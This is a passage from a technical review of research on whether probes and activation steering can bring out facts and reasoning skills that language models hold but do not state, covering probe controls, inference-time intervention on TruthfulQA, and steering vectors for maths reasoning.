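A probe might succeed because its training examples taught it the task, in which case some of the knowledge is in the probe and not in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in probes for grammar. They assigned each word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels. Pretraining doesn't teach a language model random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random ones. A more flexible probe got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the flexible probe was much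 better at memorising, so its success is much weaker evidence that the model encodes parts of speech.

Memorising is less of a concern with facts, because a probe can't learn who wrote one book from questions about other books, and Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that appeared in both the training and test sets. But the probe could still learn shortcuts, such as favouring a large record label that may be the right answer to many questions. The correct answers in its training data also matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled from a model at a setting that makes its output unusually random. So the probe might have learned to favour tidily written names, which would raise its scores for the correct answers that the researchers added by hand.

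Researchers have several controls for such effects, although *Inside-Out* does not report using them. One is to run the probe on a network with random weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using true and false statements about animals. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their probes all scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the same model with random weights. This is good evidence that the probes detect something learned in pretraining, though the test covered only one easy topic.

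Networks with random weights still pass on some information about the words they read. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a probe on GPT-2 with random weights and got 48% of parts of speech right, compared with 13% for always guessing the most common one. They also found a problem with Hewitt and Liang's control. Accuracy on random labels fell from 70% to 46% when they replaced the pretrained GPT-2 with the random one, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

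A stricter control would train the probe on some relations, such as authors and spouses, and test it on another, such as record labels. If the probe succeeded, shortcuts specific to one relation could not easily explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because probes for truth often transfer badly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they fail on tasks that differ markedly from the training task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets helped. Transfer also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes did no better than chance on any of six topics for Llama-2 7B, but beat chance on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 70B.

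Even a probe that has learned no shortcuts may detect something other than truth. A model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the name and the city often appear together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates these errors from ones where the model had no strong association to draw on. For Llama-3 8B, error-detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without such an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that came from one. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false.

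The *Inside-Out* probe might therefore rank a person's spouse above a stranger because the model links the two names, even if it doesn't store the fact that they are married. The experiment makes this less likely by drawing the wrong candidates from the model's own guesses, many of which are probably linked to the person too.

### Is the knowledge hidden from the output?

The definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to outperform every possible external score. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores and trained none of them, so the probe had the advantage of training as well as access to activations.

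*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which a model's output scores reveal the correct answer even when the model doesn't choose it. Suppose A and B are each correct half the time. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct, so it always answers A. A probe on its activations might identify the correct answer every time, but so would anyone who looked at the score for B.

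They then trained one classifier on the final activation of Pythia-1.4B and another on its output scores. The model had to recall which task the prompt had assigned to a name. On the 193 questions the model got wrong, the classifier trained on activations found the right task 14% of the time, and the one trained on output scores found it 18% of the time. They detected no advantage for the activations. However, the facts came from the prompt, so the result may not hold for facts stored in the weights.

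Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar pattern in logic problems. They asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. However, its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid. This difference separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. Subtracting a constant from the difference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUROC was only 0.008.

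A constant shift can't explain the *Inside-Out* gap, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic and mazes, not stored facts. Their more directly worrying result is that when models wrote conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues compare short answers to the same question, which limits such cues, but finding out how much would require the same check.

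Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found better support for knowledge specific to a model. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Both worked about equally well, largely because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where the models differed, probes using the model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for maths.

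So models probably hold some facts that their outputs don't reveal. But the 40% figure compares a trained probe with three untrained scores, and a better external score might narrow the gap.

### Decoding a fact, using it and stating it

If a probe can decode a fact, the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it, and there may be no practical way to make the model state it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could decode little from them. In the last layer, probes could decode the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

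Researchers have to change the information a probe reads to find out whether the model uses it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) found a direction that separates the option a model recognises as correct from the other options in a multiple-choice question. Adding this direction at a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore uses the direction at least sometimes. But the edit produced wrong answers, so it doesn't show that a similar edit would bring out facts the model stores but doesn't state.

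Ravulapalli and Chadha came closer to showing that. They steered Pythia-1.4B towards whichever task their probe had decoded, without using the correct answer. This fixed 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 when they steered in a random direction. Here too, the information came from the prompt.

Some of the strongest evidence about facts stored in the weights does not require a probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

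GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The passages may have helped the models guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that were hard to guess. Reasoning brings in no outside information, so the recovered facts must have come from the weights, either directly or by inference. The researchers suggest that what *Inside-Out* calls hidden knowledge may be knowledge the right prompt would bring out.

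This would fit with *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which finds only a small gap between probes and answers on tests of knowledge. When the options are given, the model only has to recognise the right one. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that models could recognise the answers to reversed questions as well as those to direct ones.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) traced many failures to the start of the answer. Giving 16 models the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. But the first token is also a hint, so a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the answer.

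Sok and colleagues separated knowledge from the hint by comparing correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and were about equally likely. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This shows some knowledge beyond the hint, but the effect was fairly small.

Recognising the right start of an answer did not help a model find that start. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the answer it continued most confidently. This worked little better than an ordinary search for likely answers, because the model was usually still more confident in its own wrong start. An activation edit made without using the correct answer would have to overcome the same preference.

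## Can an activation edit make a model state the truths it stores?

The best-known attempt to do this is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which used the first LLaMA models. Its method does little for some newer models, but later truthfulness edits build on it and mostly use the same test.

That test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), has 817 questions written so that people who hold a common misconception would get them wrong. One question asks what drinking Red Bull gives you, and LLaMA-7B answered "Red Bull gives you wings." A model that learns from human writing picks up the slogan along with facts about the drink, so a model that answers wrongly may well have stored the right answer too. This makes TruthfulQA a favourable test for elicitation, but success on it is little evidence that an edit can bring out facts that are merely obscure.

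### Inference-time intervention, step by step

Inference-time intervention (ITI) edits the outputs of attention heads before they reach the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and the method changes only a few of them:

1. Pair each question with its reference answers, true and false. This gives 5,918 labelled pairs. Run the model on each pair and record every head's output at the last token.
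2. Train a linear probe on each head, using four fifths of the pairs, and test it on the rest.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues kept 48.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction θ from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the outputs along θ.
5. While the model writes an answer, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head, and do so again at every new token.

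In symbols, the attention part of a layer becomes

x′ = x + Σ Q_h ( Att_h(P_h x) + α σ_h θ_h ), summed over the heads h

Here x is the residual stream, P_h maps it into the head's smaller space, Att_h is the attention step, and Q_h maps the result back. θ_h is zero for heads the method doesn't edit. Li and colleagues chose α = 15, so the edit shifts each chosen head's activation by 15 standard deviations along θ_h, far outside its normal range.

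They also tried using the probe's own weights as the direction. On a score that multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, this raised LLaMA-7B from 30.5% to only 34.8%, while the difference of averages raised it to 42.3% and a random direction to 31.2%. A direction can predict truth well by relying on features that are merely correlated with truth. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) also found that the best directions for probing and steering differ in three newer models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was.

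The best single probe classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, but only about 30% of the answers that LLaMA-7B wrote were truthful. Li and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the model contains information that it doesn't express in its answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56% of the time, since the questions have more false reference answers than true ones. Written answers have no equivalent baseline.

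ITI's most quoted result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. ITI raised Alpaca's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract refers to this combined score as truthfulness.

### Recovered facts or greater caution?

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question. For this reason, the benchmark also scores informativeness. With ITI, LLaMA-7B's truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 54.5% in one full run, while its informative answers fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. Outright refusals therefore explain little of the gain at that strength. At higher strengths, the model said "I have no comment" increasingly often, and the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness fell.

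However, an answer can count as informative without answering the question. Li and colleagues printed the model's answers with and without the edit, so this can be checked. Three categories, with 46 questions in total, ask about an obscure person or thing that shares part of its name with a famous one. One question describes a software executive and chess player named Elon. The correct answer is Elon Gasper, but the unedited model said Elon Musk. ITI changed 13 of the 46 answers from false to truthful, but none of the 13 gives the right name. In three, the model declines to answer, and in two it stops after a single word, such as "Jennifer". Most of the others describe the wrong person or thing. For Elon Gasper, the edited model wrote a short biography of Musk. The edit also changed one correct answer, the United Arab Emirates, to the United States.

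Other categories contain better candidates for recovered knowledge. Asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, the unedited model said that global warming is not happening, and the edited one said that cold weather tells us nothing about it. The edit also changed the model's answer about Red Bull to say that it is a caffeinated energy drink. But the automatic judge was lenient here too. Asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the unedited model said that he murdered him, and the edited one said that the two men were not contemporaries. The judge accepted the edited answer even though they were contemporaries.

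In the multiple-choice version of the test, the model can't be evasive, because the score depends on whether it gives a true answer a higher probability than every false one. Alpaca's score rose only from 27.8% to 31.9% on this version but doubled on written answers, which suggests that much of the gain on written answers came from a change in how the model answers.

The paper's best evidence for elicitation is that the edit also improved accuracy on other question sets. Li and colleagues kept the directions and all other settings from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The labels did not include the answers to these questions, so the knowledge behind the improvement probably came from the model's weights. But all three tests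 were multiple choice, and in the first two the model only had to prefer the true answer to a false one written by GPT-4, which is much easier than producing the true answer itself.

A prompt with solved examples did better than the activation edit, ITI. When each method could use 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B's combined score was 49.5% with the prompt, 43.5% with ITI, and 51.4% with both.

### One strength does not suit every question

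In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied ITI to Llama-2-Chat-7B at strengths from 5 to 25. The model answered some questions correctly only at low strengths and others only at high ones. It answered "What flag is red and has a gold star?" incorrectly at every strength tested.

Their method, LITO, therefore runs the model at five strengths. A small recurrent network, which they trained on labelled questions, estimates from the model's last-layer activations whether each answer is correct. LITO returns the most confident of the answers that pass, or "I have no comment" if none does. To score it, they combined accuracy with truthfulness, which they defined as the share of answers that are either correct or refusals:

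TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and never refuses. Its share of correct answers and its truthfulness are both 30%, so TA is 30%. If it then declines to answer 35 of the 70 questions it got wrong, its truthfulness rises to 65% and TA rises to 44%, although it gives no more correct answers.

On Natural Questions, Llama-2-Chat-7B had a TA of 29.2. ITI raised it to 31.7, even with the best of the five strengths chosen in hindsight, and LITO raised it to 38.8. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say that LITO trades some accuracy for truthfulness, so most of its advantage over ITI must come from better selection of which questions to refuse. This is useful and draws on information in the activations, but it brings out the model's uncertainty more than its knowledge of facts.

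### Results on newer models

Newer models score much higher before any edit, so an edit has less room to improve them. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, applied ITI to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the share of answers both truthful and informative fell from 59% to 56% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). The test used 100 questions, so a change this small could be chance. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its score from 61% to 73% on 200 TruthfulQA questions, and from 75.6% to 81.2% on TriviaQA. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers many facts that models can't recall directly.

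Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, found that ITI cut the multiple-choice score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.2% to 24.5%. They suspect this is because of a newer design in which several attention heads share some of their parameters. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports slight gains from ITI on the older Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows how ITI changed written answers to TruthfulQA. The judges and their instructions differ, so only the change within each row means much.

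| Model | Truthful answers (%) | Informative answers (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 54.5 | 96.7 → 93.3 | Li and colleagues |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | about 93 → 84 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 33.3 → 54.6 | 5.3 → 6.2 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.4 → 57.6 | 25.6 → 27.8 | *The Truth Stays in the Family* |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66 → 68 | 69 → 65 | Sun |
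| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.1 → 57.5 | 22.7 → 25.8 | Zhan and colleagues |

Zhan and colleagues improved on ITI by replacing its linear probes with a small neural network that picks out the relevant heads. Their method raised the multiple-choice score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 44.4%. The model's written answers also became more truthful (80.6%) and much more informative (39.8%), so caution can't explain the improvement. With the same method, 77.6% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers were truthful but only 27.6% were informative, so at least half of all its answers were truthful without telling the user much.

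*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) offers stronger evidence that truthfulness edits do more than make models cautious. Its edit raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17%, while more than 96% of the answers remained informative. Refusals can therefore explain hardly any of the gain, although an informative answer may still not address the question, as with the biography of Musk.

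### When the model lacks the answer

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated errors of ignorance from errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. They asked each question six times. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the model as ignorant. If it appeared every time, they changed the prompt, for instance by adding some wrong answers to other questions, and collected the cases where the model now answered wrongly. Telling the model to be factual and precise then corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1 to 3% of the errors of ignorance.

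That experiment used a prompt, but *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) argues that activation edits have the same limit, and that a model needs outside knowledge or more training when it doesn't know the answer.

When a model lacks the answer to a question, an edit can still make it more truthful by making it abstain. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) describes an edit that adds a direction associated with unfamiliar names. On 400 questions about people and things unfamiliar to the model, the edit raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316. For the question about an election held after training ended, abstaining is the best result an edit could achieve without outside information.

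Steering a model to abstain from unanswerable questions can also make it abstain from answerable ones. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) gave models a passage and a question, and steered their activations along a direction associated with questions the passage could not answer. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones.

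Sadeghi and Becker tested how an edit towards "unknown" affects different kinds of error. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, and recorded each model's most likely answer and five random samples. When all six answers were wrong and the model kept changing its answer, the edit raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points. When the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of the five samples, the edit raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points. It therefore had the least effect on repeated errors, which look the most like knowledge. The edit also rarely produced a correct answer on questions where one of the samples had been right, though pushing a model towards "unknown" is not a good way to find a correct answer.

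A more direct attempt at correction failed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models of up to seven billion parameters along the direction a probe had found for detecting false answers. It tried six strengths on each model, and no false answer became correct. The paper suggests that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that the edit was too crude. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the edit changed one layer at one position, whereas ITI changes dozens of heads at every token. A probe's direction was also the weaker choice in Li and colleagues' comparison.

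### What the labels contribute

ITI uses labelled answers to choose the heads and to compute the directions. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues split the questions in half and tested each half with an edit made from the other. The labels could therefore teach the model what true answers in TruthfulQA tend to look like, but could not give it the answers to the test questions.

True and false answers in TruthfulQA are worded differently. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could answer 79.6% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly with the question hidden. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that gives one true and one false answer, similar in format and length where possible. Even in that version, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the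 false ones. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a classifier using six features of the wording, such as negation, hedging and length, picks out the true answers 68.9% of the time without the question.

A direction computed from such labels may partly encode the tone of someone correcting a myth. Pushing a model towards that tone would raise its score on questions where the tempting answer is a myth, whether or not the model stores the correct answer.

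The risk is greater when training fits the edit to the labels. Zhan and colleagues compared ITI with LoFiT, which trains its vectors this way. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI raised the original multiple-choice score from 28.5% to 32.8%, while LoFiT raised it to 59.6%. LoFiT may have brought out far more knowledge, but the decision tree scored much higher without reading the questions.

An edit that only has to locate something already in the model should need few labels. ITI fits this expectation, since its truthfulness score levelled off after relatively few examples. Zhan and colleagues' method needed more. It raised the multiple-choice score of Qwen2.5-7B from 39.5% to 45.6% with all of its training data, but only to 40.3% with half. *LinEAS* (2025) likewise reports that the largest gains in its comparison required 1,024 labelled samples. The extra labels may have added information about the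 test to these edits, or they may just have given a less noisy estimate of a direction the model already had.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining produces the direction itself. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took truth directions from base models and used them to steer the post-trained versions. On statements about cities, the base model's direction worked about as well in Mistral-7B-Instruct as that model's own, with a difference of 0.02 in the measured effect. For simple statements like these, the direction found using labels seems to exist before post-training.

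## How much of what reasoning training adds can steering reproduce?

Researchers have also used activation edits to bring out skills, particularly reasoning at length to solve problems. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and it usually does much better at maths than the base model it was trained from. Developers train these models either by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, or by distillation, where the model learns to imitate a stronger reasoning model's worked solutions. If steering a base model produced the same improvement, that would suggest the base model could already reason and training mostly brought the ability out.

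### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid of two models. The base model writes the text, while the reasoning model reads along and controls the steering. They made it as follows:

1. Have the reasoning model answer 12,102 exam-style questions, which gives about 430,000 sentences of working. Average its activations over each sentence.
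2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these averages. This is a small network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each average from at most three of them. Each direction then stands for a category of reasoning step, such as breaking a problem into parts, doing arithmetic or checking a result. Lists of 10 to 20 categories worked reasonably well.
3. For each category, fit a steering vector in the base model. Gradient descent adjusts the vector until the base model gives more probability to what the reasoning model wrote at such a step, and less to its own continuation. Fit one more vector, a general one, to random samples of the reasoning model's working.
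4. While the base model writes, run the reasoning model on the same text. When the autoencoder detects a category in the reasoning model's activations, add the matching vector to the base model's activations.

Venhoff and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap that the hybrid recovered:

share recovered = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

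Their best result was on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4%, the reasoning model QwQ-32B 86.4%, and the hybrid 84.4%. The hybrid recovered 21 of the 23 points separating the two models, or 91%, by steering 12% of the tokens.

The other pairs did less well. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%, while its distilled partner scored 79.8%. On GSM8K, steering closed at most 82% of the gap, but that was 1.8 points out of 2.2. Differences that small mean little, since Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH500 differed between two comparisons, at 59.4% and 63.4%.

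In 2026 Venhoff and colleagues published a revised version with nine pairs of models. When the partner had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap, with steering on roughly 5 to 12% of the tokens. When the partner was a distilled model, the hybrid recovered only about 11%. These figures are a better guide than the 91%, which came from the most successful pair in the first version.

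Venhoff and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining, and that reasoning training mainly teaches them when to use each one.

### How much did the reasoning model pass on?

The hybrid never changes the base model's weights, but it does receive information from the reasoning model. Its steering vectors are trained rather than computed as differences between the base model's own activations. In the revised version, training focused on positions where the base model's top prediction differed from the token the reasoning model produced, and adjusted the vectors so that the base model would predict that token. More than half of the training questions came from the same collection as MATH500, though none were in MATH500 itself.

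Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors can't hold the solutions to hundreds of different problems. They are surely right about the vectors, but the revised version also trains a small network that reads the base model's activations and sets the strength of each vector. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 15 vectors contain 53,760 numbers, while this network has about 1.8 million weights. It could learn a lot about when adding a given vector is useful.

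The reasoning model's steering choices also supply information about the particular problem. At each token, the hybrid adds one of 15 vectors or none. If it steers 12% of the tokens, these choices can carry at most about one bit per token, or about 500 bits over a 500-token solution. A numerical answer often takes fewer than 20 bits. The choices could easily contain hints, though there is no reason to think they encode the full answer.

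One problem in the revised version is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. Rejecting the first answer was a large part of solving the problem. The base model may have rejected it unaided, or the reasoning model may have detected the mistake and triggered a vector that led to the check. In the second case, the timing of the steering passed on part of the reasoning model's skill.

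Venhoff and colleagues tested the importance of the timing by removing parts of their best hybrid. The general vector alone raised the base model's score from 63.4% to 76.8%, nearly two thirds of the full gain. Adding the category vectors in a random order raised it to 77.8%, and adding them at the times set by the reasoning model raised it to 84.4%. They present these figures as evidence that the categories and the timing matter. The general vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain hints about any one of them. The 13-point gain from this vector is therefore better evidence of elicitation than the full 21-point gain, provided the reasoning model did not also adjust the vector's strength from token to token.

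Another experiment shows how misleading the share recovered can be. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replaced some of a model's tokens instead of editing its activations. A 0.6-billion-parameter base model generated each solution, but an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed sharply. The small model alone averaged 13.0% on six maths tests. The average rose to 29.1% when the larger model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and to 52.4% when it supplied about 13%.

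The small model's own reasoning version scored 43.4%, so by Venhoff and colleagues' measure, the base model with 13% of its tokens replaced recovered about 130% of the gap. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school contest, the base model with replaced tokens scored 32.5% and the small reasoning model only 9.2%. It is more likely that the larger model contributed some of its own ability than that reasoning training failed to bring out everything the small model can do. A token carries much more information than a steering vector, because the larger model chooses it from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, so Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid probably received less help. Still, a few well-placed interventions can clearly transfer ability as well as elicit it.

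Shen and colleagues also found evidence that a base model contains much of the information about when to intervene. The two models tended to disagree where the base model was most uncertain about its next token. Letting the larger model take over based on this uncertainty alone still recovered most of its performance, measured over eight attempts per problem. The steering experiment would be more convincing if it similarly used the base model's own activations to decide when to add each vector, because the reasoning model could then no longer supply hints about the problem.

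### Backtracking

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they drop one line of argument and try another, typically after writing "Wait" or "Hmm". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into it to find where this behavior comes from.

They had GPT-4o mark the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 chains of thought. They then ran both models on this text and recorded their activations 8 to 13 tokens before each marked sentence. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the text as a whole to get a steering vector. These vectors are harvested from activations, not trained to cause backtracking.

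The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack much more often and worked about as well as the reasoning model's own vector. The two vectors pointed in similar directions (their cosine similarity was 0.74, where 1 means the same direction). Yet neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector also did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something earlier in the process. Ward and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents some concept relevant to backtracking, and that the reasoning model learned to use it during training.

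This result makes Venhoff and colleagues' distinction between "knowing how" and "learning when" look less sharp. If training connected an existing signal to a new response, it built part of the mechanism, even though it used material from pretraining. A fitted vector might succeed in the base model where a harvested one fails because fitting supplies the missing connection, or because fitting finds a different direction that activates a mechanism the base model already has. The two experiments don't show which explanation is right, although Ward and colleagues used the same pair of models for which the hybrid recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH500.

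The evidence on backtracking is also limited. It comes from one pair of models, and Ward and colleagues measured steering's effect by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed any backtracking the base model expressed in other words. The backtracking direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed. Random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often too, though the backtracking vector had a much larger effect.

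### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Steering vectors can also be trained without a reasoning model. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector at the end of every layer and trained only these vectors by reinforcement learning. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with training a LoRA adapter or all of the weights in the same way. The table shows average accuracy (%) on GSM8K and on MATH500, after training on other problems from the same collection as each test.

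| Model | Test | Before training | Steering vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
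| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The steering vectors achieved about 80% or more of the gain from training all the weights in every case, and in one case they exceeded it. However, a large part of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement was probably learning to set out its working and put the answer in a box. It scored 1.1% on GSM8K before training, but the same model scored 37.8% in the hybrid experiment, where the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

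Sinii and colleagues take their results as evidence that the base models could already reason. But they assume that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. That is the claim in dispute, so their results can't confirm it.

The training method gives a better reason to think that the vectors elicited an ability. The reward depends only on whether an attempt was right, so training never shows the model a correct solution that it did not write itself. Morris and colleagues, who raised maths scores by training 13 numbers, point out that each reward carries at most one bit of information. They went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 kilobytes.

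Their GSM8K result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because they give the untrained model's score as 76% in one comparison and 88.2% in another. The 13 numbers therefore added either 15 points or fewer than four. Across six maths tests, most of them harder, the 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%. That is about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, which raised the average to 55.2%.

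A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), examines what trained steering vectors do inside the network by training a vector at only one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. It mainly raised the probability that the solution would begin with the word "To". When the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the base model's answer, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step" and the effect was smaller.

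This is very good evidence of elicitation, because the word "To" contains no mathematics. It probably leads the model into text in which people work through a problem. A vector one layer earlier had a slightly larger effect. It shifted the model towards words about working, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and towards the symbols that begin a comment in code.

Many of these vectors also worked in related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. For the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figure was 94%. So the vectors must rely largely on structure that the models share from pretraining. But transfer sometimes failed. For example, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

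### What a base model can solve in many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, before and after training.

Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each one in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994). That is also its expected pass@100, while the trained model's is 50%. The base model overtakes the trained one at about 14 attempts.

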